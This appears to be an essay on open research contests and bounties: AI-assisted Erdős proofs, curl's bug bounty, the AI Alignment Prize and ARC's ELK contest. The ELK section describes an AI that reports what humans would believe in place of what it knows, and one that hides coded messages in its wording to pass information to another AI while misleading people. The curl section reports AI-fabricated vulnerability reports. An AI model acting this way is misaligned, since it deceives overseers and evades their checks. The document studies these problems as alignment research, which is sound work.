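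Another correction came after a mathematician used Aristotle, an AI system that writes machine-checkable proofs, to settle problem 124 in November. The proof was valid, but the website's wording allowed an easier version of the problem than another Erdős had posed. A proof checker can confirm that a proof matches a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the question they meant to ask and that nobody has already answered it.

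In January 2026 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, an amateur, used GPT-5.2 and Aristotle on Erdős problem 728. The first attempt relied on loose wording in the problem statement. Visitors to the site then worked out what Erdős probably meant, and the tools proved that version too. Tao concluded that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, but noted that similar results already existed.

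These cases show that someone without a research career can now produce a correct proof of something new, at least when other people promptly correct mistakes. They are weak evidence of how often this works, because people tend to announce successes and forget failures. It is also unclear how much an amateur adds by choosing a problem and passing on feedback. If the model does nearly all the mathematics, another person with the same subscription might have got the same proof a week later.

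### The curl bug bounty

Curl is software for transferring data over networks. It runs in phones, cars and televisions, so a security flaw can affect many people. From April 2019 the curl project paid outsiders who reported genuine flaws. The scheme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000, or about $1,150 for each one. By late 2024, 27 people had earned its 69 rewards, with 44 going to the top five and 25 of those to one person.

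Until then the maintainers had confirmed about 15% of reports as vulnerabilities. In 2025 the figure fell below 5%, as people sent in long, convincing accounts of flaws that AI models had made up. Three or four members of the security team read each report, typically for at least half an hour each. If 3.5 people spend an hour each on a report, finding one real vulnerability takes about 23 hours of reading when 15% of reports are real and 70 hours when 5% are. Some of the team had only about three hours a week for this work.

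According to LWN, a news site about free software, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He also banned people, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. The project then ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

Reports soon improved, but in April Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. He said that 15 to 16% were real vulnerabilities. Almost every reporter now used AI. Reporters were finding these flaws without payment, so at least by then the project didn't need a bounty to attract useful work.

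Ending the payments probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement. Maintainers of 27 other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend, which suggests that better AI models were responsible. Money also doesn't fully explain the earlier flood of reports, since other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Rails, had seen no comparable rise. The bounty may have made curl more attractive to people hoping for easy money, but curl's experience doesn't show that sponsors can improve entries by removing a prize.

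The better reports were also harder to dismiss. By the middle of 2026 the team was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg's wife had begun to worry about his hours. The project refused all vulnerability reports in July, and *What the bliss taught us* (2026) records relief among the maintainers and almost no downside for them. In his *Daniel's week* email of 14 August, Stenberg (2026) described the number of reports as still rather low, though one worthless AI-written report had arrived that day. By autumn reports were arriving in large numbers again, and the project decided to handle less serious ones in public so that more people could help assess them.

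One of curl's maintainers also applied to enrol the project in an Anthropic service that scans open-source code for security flaws. The first batch contained 45 supposed vulnerabilities, of which the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. A company can therefore supply in one morning what hundreds of outsiders might have sent separately. Volunteers who only forward a model's output will find it increasingly hard to contribute, but those who check the output and write a working fix still save the maintainers time.

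### Which conditions alignment research meets

The successful projects had problems that people could divide up, or at least approach from several directions. Checking a contribution took much less time than producing it. Contributors also found out quickly whether they had made progress, from a score, a shrinking list of machines or another person's reply. Quick checking has become the most important of these features, because AI has made it much easier to produce something that looks like a contribution.

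An open call saves experts' time if checking all the entries takes less time than producing the good ones would. Suppose an expert could do a piece of work in 40 hours and needs two hours to check someone else's attempt. An open call then saves time if more than one attempt in 20 is good. If checking takes 20 hours, more than half must be good, which is unlikely when anyone can enter. Grunewald estimates that judging the 2022 prize for new philanthropic causes took about 200 hours. If AI tools led to ten times as many entries, the judges would need 2,000 hours to give each one the same attention.

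Some alignment work fits these conditions well. If someone claims to have found an input that makes a model ignore its safety rules, an organiser can try it. Volunteers can split up a list of published experiments and try to reproduce them. Software for studying models can come with automatic tests, as curl does. A proposed change to curl's code has to pass about 200 automated checks before anyone reads it.

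Interpretability only partly meets the conditions. People can divide up the components of a small model and study them on modest computers, and anyone can rerun their code. But an explanation of what a component does may fit the examples its author chose and fail on others. The judge has to look for those failures, which can take longer than finding the explanation. A hidden set of test cases, like ARC's hidden puzzles, would make checking faster if the organisers could agree on what a correct explanation should predict.

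Mathematical work on alignment has the same weakness as the Erdős problems, but more seriously. Coq can check the proof of a theorem about an AI system that accepts correction from its operators, but it can't check whether the theorem's definition of "accepts correction" describes the behaviour people want. Experts can often settle the intended meaning of an Erdős problem in a few days, whereas finding the right definition may be most of the research in alignment.

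Conceptual and strategic arguments are the worst fit for open projects. One weak step can undermine everything that follows, so it is hard to give different parts to different people, and specialists may still disagree after reading the whole argument carefully. Forum moderators also have to deal with AI-written posts. Polymath offers some hope, because people can share the work of criticism even when they can't divide up the argument. In 2010 a public group using Polymath's methods examined a claimed proof that P ≠ NP, which would have settled a famous open problem in computer science, and reached a strong consensus that the proof's errors were probably beyond repair. But the group included experts who were willing to drop other work because the claim was so important, and an unknown author's essay on alignment will rarely get that much expert attention.

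Some volunteer groups already do AI research in the open, including EleutherAI, which began on Discord. According to *On open-science research labs on discord, and getting more people*, a post on LessWrong, ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted four of the group's eight submissions in one year. AI suits such groups because members can do much of the work with a computer and public data. The post also says that members abandon many projects early, chatbots send cranks to the servers, and capable newcomers leave because every project looks too hard, even though a week's work might have shown them that they could help.

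The post recommends that people be able to reproduce a published paper before they try to write their own, and says that a project usually needs at least one skilled leader. In the four larger projects, too, someone with a salary or other funding usually coordinated the work. Universities employed the mathematicians who started Polymath. A company funded Stérin's work on the Busy Beaver Challenge with help from French state research schemes, and the Vesuvius and ARC organisers had donors. A sponsor who wants amateurs to contribute to alignment might therefore get more from paying one person to divide up a problem and answer newcomers promptly than from adding the same money to a prize.

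## The AI Alignment Prize of 2017 to 2019

The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize paid for conceptual writing, although it is a poor fit for open contests. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, and Vladimir Slepnev, a regular contributor to LessWrong, ran the prize without the backing of any organisation. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, funded it. They held four rounds in 14 months, then stopped because the number of entrants kept falling. Winners, losers and people who had never entered discussed the results in public comment threads. The threads include first-hand accounts of how the prize affected people's plans, but only from those who chose to comment.

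### Rules, judging and feedback

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017), in *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, offered $5,000 for new ideas about aligning AI that is more intelligent than people. Entrants had to publish previously unpublished work online between 3 November and 31 December 2017 and send in a link. The work could be technical, philosophical or strategic, and of any length. Teams could enter, and so could people who thought alignment was a smaller problem than others believed. Research on the dangers of existing machine-learning systems didn't qualify. The money would go to between one and five winners, with at least $2,500 for first place.

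The judging was openly subjective, and Christiano made the final decision. The organisers linked to a list of possible topics but gave no scoring criteria beyond novelty. One commenter couldn't tell whether entering would be worth the time because they didn't know what kind of writing the organisers wanted. Another, whpearson, suggested linking to several very different articles that would have made the shortlist. After the first round, a reader said it had never occurred to them that a blog post would count.

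Someone who worked on alignment for a living asked whether to stay out of the contest to leave room for newcomers. The organisers replied that they "certainly don't want to exclude experts". Letting experts enter made sense if the organisers wanted the best ideas, but a commenter had already asked what chance an amateur would have against professionals.

Another reader pointed out that the rules also rewarded waiting, because late entrants could read the early entries and improve on them. This reader wanted Christiano to promise credit to the earlier author whenever a later entry built on their idea, much as the genetics contest paid programmers whose code the winners had used. The organisers instead encouraged early entry by offering comments on drafts that arrived well before the deadline, so that authors could revise them.

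The judges gave most of these comments privately, by email. One entrant sent in an unfinished extension of a 2015 paper on corrigibility (whether an AI system accepts correction) to find out if it was on the right track, and later posted a version that fixed one of its problems. People who entered at the last minute didn't automatically hear back, but at least two who asked after the results got an email. One of them, who described himself as a dabbler, had already thanked the judges for teaching him how critics think. When Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) announced the first results, they warned that they might not manage as much feedback if the number of entries kept growing. Slepnev then published a summary of the judges' typical comments, so later entrants could learn from them without more work from the judges.

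The organisers refused to publish a list of losing entries because they thought much of the prize's value came from drawing attention only to the winners. A reader replied that a clearly labelled list would let people choose what to read. Losing entrants could get advice from the judges, but they got no public recognition unless readers commented on their posts.

Some entrants badly wanted those comments. One first-round winner wrote that comments offering a new perspective could be almost more rewarding than money. This was probably John Maxwell, since Tom Everitt, who won the second round, later credited Maxwell with the view that recognition mattered more than cash, a view Everitt shared. Another reader regretted not writing more comments, but said the entries were so long and serious that each seemed to need a solid block of time.

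### Four rounds

The organisers tripled the first prize pool after receiving far more entries than they had hoped. They promised at least $10,000 in each later round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open for entries | Nov–Dec 2017 | Jan–Mar 2018 | Apr–Jun 2018 | Jul–Dec 2018 |
| Length | 8 weeks | 11 weeks | 11 weeks | 24 weeks |
| Entries | About 40 | 37 | 12 | 10 |
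| Total paid | $15,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Paid per entry | $375 | $405 | $833 | $2,000 |
| Awards | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Awards to people listed with an institution | 4 | 4 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Awards to people listed as unaffiliated | 2 | 1 | Not stated | Not stated |

The awards add up to $60,000. LessWrong's summary page, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* (2022), gives the total as $50,000, but its own figures for the four rounds also add up to $60,000.

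Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) won first prize in the first round for a post classifying how optimising for a stand-in measure can fail to achieve the real goal. In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave first prize to Everitt and Marcus Hutter, both of the Australian National University, for a long paper on sources of misalignment in learning agents. Vanessa Kosoy, listed earlier with MIRI, won the third round for an essay explaining her research agenda. In the fourth round, Alexander Turner, a student, shared first place with Abram Demski and Garrabrant, who had written a series of posts on agents that are part of the world they reason about.

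Of the $30,000 paid in the first two rounds, $25,000 went to people with a listed institution. The three unaffiliated winners, Maxwell, Alex Mennen and Alex Zhu, received $5,000 between them. Over the whole contest, fourteen people won something, but Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner had a part in eight of the 17 awards, and those eight were worth $38,000. Nobody could have lived on the prizes, since even Kosoy, who won three times, earned only $11,500 from them.

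### Why fewer people entered

The fall from 37 entries to 12 may be smaller than it looks, because Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) switched from counting entries to counting participants in the third round, and some people in the second round had submitted several papers and posts. The fourth round allowed only one entry per person and received no more than ten, so participation clearly didn't recover.

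After the third round the organisers suspected that two and a half months was too short, and they kept the next round open until the end of the year. This explanation doesn't fit the entry counts well, because the shortest round attracted the most entries and the longest attracted the fewest, a drop from about 21 a month to fewer than two. The third round had also accepted any post since 1 January that its author hadn't already entered, so people could submit six months of work. Longer deadlines may still have allowed better entries. The organisers paid twice the promised minimum in the fourth round, which suggests they were pleased with the entries.

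Slepnev thought the first couple of rounds had attracted people because the prize was new, and neither he nor his colleagues had any good ideas for making it grow again. This fits the general decline, but it would fit almost any decline, and the second round had nearly as many entries as the first. The early rounds may also have used up a stock of half-written ideas. Garrabrant had such a draft, and another entrant had been thinking about an idea for months before the contest prompted him to write it up. Once people had submitted the ideas they already had, they would have needed to do new research to enter again.

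A commenter on the final results thought that around 30 people had entered early on and then given up because the winning entries seemed more polished than anything they could produce. The figure of 30 is just the difference in the number of entries between the first and last rounds, but the commenter had felt the same way in round two and would probably have stopped if the prize had been their only reason to work. Others blamed competition from professionals. One reader came to feel that submitting wasn't worth the effort, because most winners were established people who would have done the work anyway, and forgot about the prize until its end was announced.

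The timing fits these two explanations fairly well. The steepest fall came after the second round, in which a 67-page academic paper won first prize and the only unaffiliated winner received the smallest award. An organiser's advice to learn from the winning entries may have made matters worse for some beginners, because the entries showed them both what good work looked like and how far they were from producing it.

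The prize money alone should have drawn people back. One reader argued that the number of entrants should level off above zero, because a smaller field gives each entrant a better chance. The Tullock model supports this, since each entrant's expected profit rises as the field shrinks. People couldn't calculate that profit in advance, because the organisers announced only a minimum pool and nobody knew how many others would enter. But after the third round, anyone could work out that if 12 people entered again, they would win at least $833 each on average.

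Slepnev replied that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige was the stronger incentive, but that it falls when fewer people enter, which discourages others from entering. He is probably right that the money alone wouldn't motivate large projects. At $30 an hour, the average payout per entry covered about 12 hours of work in the first round and 67 in the fourth. A reader who worked on the LessWrong website said they would have needed about a month to write something that could win, which is more time than the average payout covered even in the fourth round.

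It is less clear that the prize's prestige was falling. Well-known researchers were still winning it, which might impress employers but discourage beginners. For this reason, one commenter suggested splitting the contest in two. A conventional award would raise the field's prestige, and a separate fund would pay people without other support whenever their work met a certain standard. To stop professionals from taking the money meant for newcomers, the fund would subtract any salary or grant they had received for the same work, so a salaried researcher might get nothing.

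Slepnev expected that offering ten times as much money would mostly attract bad entries. Another reader thought no one had tried large sums properly, and that regular prizes might work if a productive researcher could expect to make a living from them. The four rounds don't show who was right, because the promised minimum stayed at $10,000 after the first. They also can't separate the effects of discouragement from those of novelty. Turner suggested surveying applicants, because his own experience might not be typical. Mowshowitz promised a post within a month on the lessons he had learned, but readers were still asking for it months later.

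### Testimony on extra work

The strongest evidence that the prize produced extra work comes from people who were already in the field. Garrabrant's winning post had been in his drafts folder for months, about 20% written, and he said he probably wouldn't have finished it without the contest. When he entered, he linked to an earlier post on the same subject and told the judges to compare the two if they wanted to pay only for the new part. The new version added a category, more examples, names for the categories and advice on avoiding each problem. He later told Mowshowitz and colleagues that finishing it had got him writing in public and had led to his other posts since then.

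Kosoy said she probably wouldn't have written her agenda essay without the prize, or would have written it much later. She usually avoids publishing anything without a substantial theorem, but an essay seemed suitable for this contest. In hindsight, she thought writing it had been a good use of her time whether or not she won.

In both cases the prize seems to have led the author to write a readable account of ideas they already had. Such accounts are easier to prompt than new research, and they can still be valuable. The organisers praised Kosoy's essay because it explained why she was working on her problems, clearly enough that others could disagree with her. For established researchers, a modest prize may work best as a reason to finish drafts.

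Winners have a reason to credit the sponsor, but Kosoy wrote her account after the contest had ended, when it could no longer help her win. Garrabrant had a stronger incentive, because he wrote his while the second round was open, and he went on to win $4,000 in it. The posts he entered were among those he had credited to the first round's prize, so he might well have written them without a second round.

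One reader with no obvious stake in the prize said it had led them to put real effort into alignment. They were confident that the money wasn't the reason, and they expected good posts on LessWrong to get comments even without a prize. They guessed that the prize had motivated them by showing that serious researchers wanted help from amateurs. They had ignored the first announcement and became interested only when they read the list of winners, which included someone they had once argued with on the forum as an equal. An organiser can show amateurs that their help is wanted without spending much, but the effect may fade if amateurs stop seeing people like themselves among the winners.

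Other people wrote nothing extra for the prize. One commenter considered writing more to compete for the money but didn't. Charlie, whom the organisers had encouraged to enter, was reading philosophical work on how words refer to things and planned to rush his write-up to meet the second deadline. He found the reading hadn't given him an idea worth a post, so he decided to wait until he had one.

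The prize money therefore came to $30,000 per additional entry if the posts by Garrabrant and Kosoy were the only ones, or about $1,200 if half of the roughly 100 entries were additional. The lower figure gives rough blog posts the same weight as the winning essays, the higher one leaves out everything Garrabrant wrote afterwards, and neither includes the judges' time.

### Paying for extra work or for good work

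The award to Everitt and Hutter started an argument about the prize's purpose. A commenter on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement of the results couldn't see the point of rewarding a 67-page paper that was already under way and happened to come out during the contest, if the aim was to prompt work that people wouldn't otherwise do.

Christiano answered that he wanted people who do high-quality alignment work to reliably have plenty of money. Refusing to pay for work that would have happened anyway would "save" money only in the sense that he would have it instead of an alignment researcher. He also thought such a rule would create bad incentives. Every winner would have to make it look plausible that they had needed the prize, so nobody could assess its real influence. He already wished that people felt less pressure to make that case.

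Several readers supported him. One thought this pressure damaged motivation. Another pointed out that if the prize was meant to raise the standing of alignment research, people had to trust that the judges were choosing the most useful work, whether or not the prize had caused it. A third compared the problem to training a forecaster. Rewarding overall accuracy and treating overconfidence as a clue about how to improve works better than directly rewarding the absence of overconfidence. By the same reasoning, a sponsor could pay for good work and study additionality without making any award depend on it.

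The critic accepted that borderline cases were hard but thought this one was clearly over the line. When an organiser asked how a rule might draw that line, the critic said they would rather leave it to the judges' discretion, because people would find ways to satisfy a rule's wording. But judges who quietly favour work they think they caused would still be guessing, and entrants would soon learn what to tell them.

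Christiano has the better argument about how to choose winners. A simple rule against salaried researchers would have excluded Garrabrant and Kosoy, who gave the clearest accounts of extra work. AISI later required that research supported by its Challenge Fund would not otherwise occur. That rule encourages the storytelling he feared, although a grant-maker can at least ask before the work begins.

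However, his argument doesn't show that a prize was a good way to spend the money. He treats paying a good researcher as worthwhile in itself, which is reasonable for someone who wants to build a well-paid field over many years. A donor who wants as much additional research as possible from $15,000 has to consider what the recipient would have done without it. Everitt said he valued the recognition more than the cash, which suggests that recognition alone could be a cheaper option for established winners.

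### Spare time

The reader who worked on LessWrong looked through the winners and found nobody with a full-time project outside alignment. All seemed either to work on alignment or to have enough financial support to concentrate on it for the contest. The reader suggested smaller prizes for good attempts that didn't succeed.

In the thread under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement* of the final results, Turner replied that he had done his third-round work in his spare time. He was then taking courses and doing research on designing molecules by computer. During the school year he had no research funding and worked part of the time as a teaching assistant. His entry proposed "whitelisting", in which an AI system may make only approved kinds of change to its surroundings. He spent perhaps five to ten hours a week on it over a few months, and also thought about it on walks, in the shower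 and in dull classes. He had the core idea within an hour of starting to think about a well-known paper on safety problems.

A single comment from Demski prompted Turner's second post. Demski had pointed out what seemed to be the worst flaw in whitelisting, that a system built this way may become "clingy" and try to stop anyone else from changing things too. Turner thought solving this would be a good use of an entire summer. He found a solution in about five hours, much of it on a flight from Amsterdam to Portland, then spent three hours making it more formal and five making it presentable. The two posts together won $2,500.

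Turner is an exception to the reader's claim, but he was not a typical amateur. He developed the idea for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, and extended it as a final project for a statistics course. His case is good evidence that someone can do prizewinning alignment research in the evenings. It is much weaker evidence about people who have a full-time job in another field and nobody like Demski reading their posts.

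### The case for stopping and the case for continuing

Turner's account persuaded another commenter, who had also started by thinking about alignment for fun, that a prize for the best work wasn't the best use of money. The commenter concluded that beginners need gradual rewards and that a competition gives them a single high-stakes gamble. The commenter thought a flatter subsidy for studying and mentoring might bring more people into the field. Someone else thought AI safety camps, where newcomers work on projects together, had been significantly more effective than the prize.

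Other readers suggested ways for the contest to encourage mentoring. One proposed a smaller prize for anyone who had substantially helped a newcomer, but saw that entrants could just add a friend's name. Another proposed that each person could win a flat prize of a few thousand dollars only once, and would then earn money when people they had mentored won. A third objected that senior researchers were the scarcest resource in the field and that paying them to mentor would take them away from their own research. This commenter preferred that they teach groups, that beginners help each other, and that people from other fields teach general research skills. In the same thread, someone, probably Kosoy, offered about four hours of mentoring a week but didn't know how to reach suitable people. That is about 200 hours a year, so at least some of the shortage came from a failure to put people in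 touch.

The strongest objection to closing the prize was that it hadn't lasted long enough. One commenter argued that if a few exceptional people produce most of the valuable research, sponsors should expect to spend the first months paying established researchers for work they would have done anyway. The commenter admitted that this wastes money in the short term, but promising newcomers might then notice that the rewards were reliable and spend a year or more learning enough to compete. Sponsors who expect important new work from newcomers within six months must believe both that alignment is fairly easy and that many people can do it. The commenter wanted sponsors to commit to future rounds in advance, because people won't spend six months developing an idea unless they trust that a prize will still exist at the end.

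The organisers never tested this, since they announced each round only after the previous one had finished. A few people were already planning around later rounds, though nobody had promised any. An entrant who missed the fourth deadline was preparing for a fifth, and a doctoral student hoped that later rounds would help get some papers finished. Three more years at $20,000 every six months would have cost $120,000. Another reader thought a commitment like that would require a lot of trust as well as money.

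Slepnev still considered the prize a good way to spend money and said its main drawback was the time it took. He had suggested cancelling it, and the others agreed. His main reason was that it isn't fun to work on a project that has stopped growing, even for an important cause. The organisers earned nothing from the prize and depended on their own enthusiasm as much as amateur researchers do.

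## Contests on AI risk from 2022 to 2026

Three years after the AI Alignment Prize ended, Paul Christiano ran another contest, with a narrower question and far more money. By then he headed the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley unrelated to the ARC Prize. In January and February 2022 the Center paid for ideas about "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which means getting an AI system to report what it knows. Other sponsors have since offered money for theorems, arguments, benchmarks and the discovery of hidden flaws in models. Some of them wanted to find new researchers at least as much as they wanted the entries.

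### The diamond in the vault

In the ELK puzzle, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It operates traps and other devices that are too complicated for people to control, while people watch the diamond through a camera. If the AI's actions replace the diamond with a fake, or let a thief put a false picture in front of the camera, the diamond will still look safe. The AI predicted what the camera would show, so it probably contains the information that the picture is misleading. The Center wanted a way to train the AI to report this when someone asks whether the diamond is safe.

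Training requires examples with known answers, so people have to use cases they understand. In those cases, the AI can answer correctly either by saying what it knows about the diamond or by working out what a person watching the video would believe and saying that. The two strategies give different answers only when the video fools people, which is when an honest answer matters most. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a less exotic case, in which an AI impresses a questioner by saying that all problems come from people the questioner already dislikes.

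### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu treat the puzzle as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which that method would still teach the AI to say what people believe. The breaker can assume the worst, for example that answering honestly takes far more computation than imitating a human observer.

One group of entrants imagined a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames and nobody can see it. An honest AI would describe the ninth and tenth attempts in almost the same way, but an AI that imitates human beliefs would say "stolen" for the first nine and "safe" for the tenth. The entrants therefore proposed penalising an AI whose answers change a lot when its internal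 state changes only a little.

The judges' counterexample was an AI that stores its knowledge as a list of sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes the list but reverses the sentence's meaning, so honest answers would also change sharply, and the penalty could favour the dishonest AI.

Another popular idea was to reward answers that help a second AI, since the truth about the vault should be useful to it. But the first AI could hide a code in its choice of words and pass on useful information while giving people false answers. Proposals that failed this way received $1,000. Some entrants blocked the code by restricting the wording and checking that answers were consistent with each other. The judges could break these versions only by assuming that the AI could hide its code in details nobody could check, such as what was happening on the far side of the moon. They considered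 this a substantial extra assumption and awarded these versions full prizes.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for any proposal that survived all the published counterexamples, even if the judges could refute it with a new counterexample. A promising idea that the Center hadn't considered could win $50,000. Entrants therefore had to meet a standard, and one person's success didn't directly reduce another's chance of winning. In the Tullock model, by contrast, every additional rival makes each entrant work less.

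But the standard could rise during the contest. If several people sent in similar ideas, the Center could publish the idea with a counterexample, which later entries also had to address. The original timetable also let the Center close the contest early if it received many entries. One reader said this made them much less willing to start, because they had other commitments and had to spread the work over several weeks. The Center later set a deadline of 15 February. A fixed date is easy for a sponsor to set and matters most to people who do research around a job.

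Entrants could email an outline, and the Center would briefly say whether it was likely to qualify, if it had time. The organisers also promised to try to answer every clarifying question, "no matter how 'dumb'". Some people thought the puzzle was about burglary and suggested glass boxes and better sensors. A few basic questions were more useful. Holden Karnofsky, a member of the Center's board, read a draft of the ELK report and asked why some very simple methods wouldn't work. The researchers had assumed readers would see why those methods would fail, so they added an explanation.

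### What the ELK contest paid for

The Center received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, or about $1,391 per proposal. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. It received about twice as many entries as the AI Alignment Prize did in all four rounds combined. Entries to that prize fell from 40 to 10 over the four rounds, by LessWrong's count. The Center's larger prizes probably helped, but the clearer task, the promise of feedback and the growth of the field since 2018 may have helped too.

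Entering was a reasonable gamble. Karnofsky estimated that his entries took 20 to 30 hours. At $30 an hour, a 25-hour entry is worthwhile if it has at least a 15% chance of winning $5,000, and about 16% of the proposals won at least that much. If each proposal had taken 25 hours, entrants would have worked about 4,900 hours in total and earned an average of $56 an hour. But Karnofsky may not be typical, and these figures exclude people who worked on the puzzle and submitted nothing.

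The contest was less successful as a way to buy new ideas. According to the Center's post on the results, several proposals contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples new to the judges, but most explored approaches they had already considered. The judges had underestimated how often entrants would have the same idea, and could describe about 90% of the proposals as variations on a few strategies. Nobody won the $50,000 prize.

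Duplication is less of a problem if the sponsor wants to find or train researchers. Someone who independently reaches an idea that professionals took seriously has shown ability, although the professionals learn nothing new. The Center said in its rules that it wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and that it would not limit rewards to ideas that were new to it.

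Judging was also harder than the rules suggest. The judges said that they had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", that their standards had differed slightly between the first and second halves of the contest, and that they didn't have time to correct mistakes. They paid $70,000 for the 30 proposals received by 14 January, an average of $2,333 each. If the final totals include this money, the other 167 proposals earned an average of $1,222. The change in standards could explain some of the gap, but late entries may also have been weaker, or new counterexamples may have made it harder to qualify.

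A single entry could create a lot of work, as a long exchange after the results showed. An entrant who had won a prize for one proposal argued that the judges had never broken another, which received only an honourable mention. One of the judges replied with a counterexample, and they debated what the proposal meant before the judge realised he had been reading a different document by the same person. He agreed that the proposal seemed more promising than others of its type, and offered a new counterexample that he had not yet worked out formally. The entrant got an unusually thorough review from a leading specialist, but the Center had only two researchers and could not have done this for 197 proposals.

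There is little evidence that the entries directly influenced the Center's later research. In 2023 the Center said it had spent about a year on "formal heuristic arguments", a way of reasoning about neural networks that is less certain than a proof but more precise than informal explanation. None of the main strategies in the results post closely resembles this. The contest may have helped persuade the Center that it needed a different approach. Soon after the contest, Xu wrote that the researchers had mostly ruled out a simple trick after about nine months of work on the problem, but he did not indicate that the contest in particular had led them to that view.

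The contest may have influenced newcomers more. One later critic thought it had helped make ELK a major influence on how a new group of researchers approached alignment, partly because they had few other concrete problems to work on. The critic wished the Center had explained more clearly why it thought the puzzle captured a central part of alignment. Nate Soares, who led MIRI, published his doubts that it did seven and nine months after the report. A contest can attract beginners to a sponsor's question before anyone has properly debated whether it is the right one.

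### Contests as a way to hire

Karnofsky (2022) said in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires". The Center worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. A contest lets people find out whether they can do the work by trying it, and gives the employer a sample of what they produce.

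The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first $70,000 went to eight people but lists only seven, apparently because Jacob Hilton won twice. Hilton received $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another. Sam Marks won the largest award, $20,000. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Scott Viteri and an anonymous entrant each won $10,000, and Maria Shakhova won $5,000.

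The Center did hire one of them, Hilton. In mid-2023 the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* listed him as one of three permanent members of its theory team, with Christiano and Xu, and he is now its executive director. But he was already an experienced researcher when he entered. MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, a short profile, says that he has a doctorate in set theory and previously worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback, among other subjects. Christiano had also worked at OpenAI, so the Center may well have known about Hilton before he entered.

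Marks is a better example of someone who came from another field. When he won, he was a doctoral student in mathematics at Harvard. According to his own page, *Samuel Marks*, he studied p-adic Hodge theory and prismatic cohomology, which are branches of pure mathematics. In the summer of 2022 he joined the first full-scale MATS programme, which had 31 participants and seven mentors. He finished his doctorate in 2023 and became a postdoctoral researcher in interpretability. He now leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, which works on honesty and related problems, according to MATS's page *Sam Marks*. His list of posts for 2025 includes one on eliciting secret knowledge from language models, a subject close to the puzzle he won the prize for.

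Marks has had the kind of career a sponsor hopes for, but it's unclear how much the contest contributed. He had enough interest and mathematical training to produce the best-paid entry in the first two weeks or so, and then had months of help from a mentored programme. He might have applied to MATS without the contest. The prize could also have helped him get in or persuaded him that he was good enough. Another early recipient, who had been on LessWrong for about a month, told the organisers that the award made them want to try harder.

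Hilton and Marks are also the easiest winners to follow because both now have prominent jobs in the field. A fair assessment would need the same information about the other winners and the entrants who won nothing. Even if most winners succeeded, the contest might only have identified people who would have succeeded anyway, which is more useful to an employer than to a donor who wants more researchers.

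Karnofsky's own entry is encouraging for a different reason: he had almost no formal technical education, yet his proposals would have won $15,000 if his place on the board hadn't made him ineligible. He did much of the thinking on walks, but he had also spent a great deal of time talking about AI safety with Christiano and others. His success suggests that long conversations with specialists can partly replace a technical degree, but most amateurs have neither. He didn't think his ideas were substantial progress, but he had come to understand the report well enough to argue with it, which was his aim.

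The Center also had a cheaper way to find people. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring!* invited applications from anyone who liked proposing the kinds of method and counterexample in the ELK report, including people with no research background. The hiring process started with a short form, followed by a two-hour remote interview and a day at the office. The Center hoped to hire one or two researchers this way in early 2022, and by mid-2023 its permanent theory staff had grown by one.

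The Center offered salaries of $150,000 to $400,000, so the contest cost about as much as a researcher's annual salary in the middle of that range. This could be a good price for finding one excellent colleague, but only if that person wouldn't have applied without the contest. For entrants who also applied for jobs, the Center could compare their contest results with their interviews and later work to check whether the contest was a useful test.

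In the 2023 round, the Center offered visiting positions of one to three months and expected to invite about half of the visitors to stay. Both sides learn much more from a trial like this than from a 25-hour contest entry, and the visitor gets a salary whether or not the work succeeds. But visitors have to leave their job or studies for a while, so a contest is still easier to enter for people who can only work in the evenings.

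### A harder test for a single job

ALTER, a research non-profit, ran a much more selective contest. It offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution made by October 2023 to the "learning-theoretic agenda", a mathematical approach to alignment. Vanessa Kosoy organised the contest because she wanted to find people who could extend this agenda. She had won the third round of the AI Alignment Prize with an essay on it.

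Kosoy said her main reason for the contest was hiring. ALTER promised to consider at least one interested author of the winning entry for a research job, though it didn't guarantee one. Kosoy would choose three finalists, and four judges would each give them up to 4 points. If no finalist scored at least 12 out of 16, ALTER would keep the money. A finalist that got no points from one judge could reach 12 only if the other three all gave it full marks.

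The Center had invited naive questions, but ALTER promised no guidance or mentoring. Kosoy saw this as an advantage because she wanted people who could work with little supervision. She still expected to comment on well-written research proposals and answer technical questions. This approach makes sense if senior researchers have little time to supervise, and it was much more likely than ELK's to find people who already had the ability. But it was much less likely to develop that ability, because it won't help a beginner become independent. One reader wrote that they were far from good enough to contribute anything meaningful.

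Another reader welcomed the deadline of more than a year, because they had often heard about contests too late to enter. Longer rounds didn't bring more entries in the AI Alignment Prize, but ALTER asked for new mathematics, which few people can produce in two months of evenings. The long deadline also meant that entrants had to support themselves for longer, with only one prize on offer and a real possibility that ALTER would not award it.

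### Paying people to disagree with a funder

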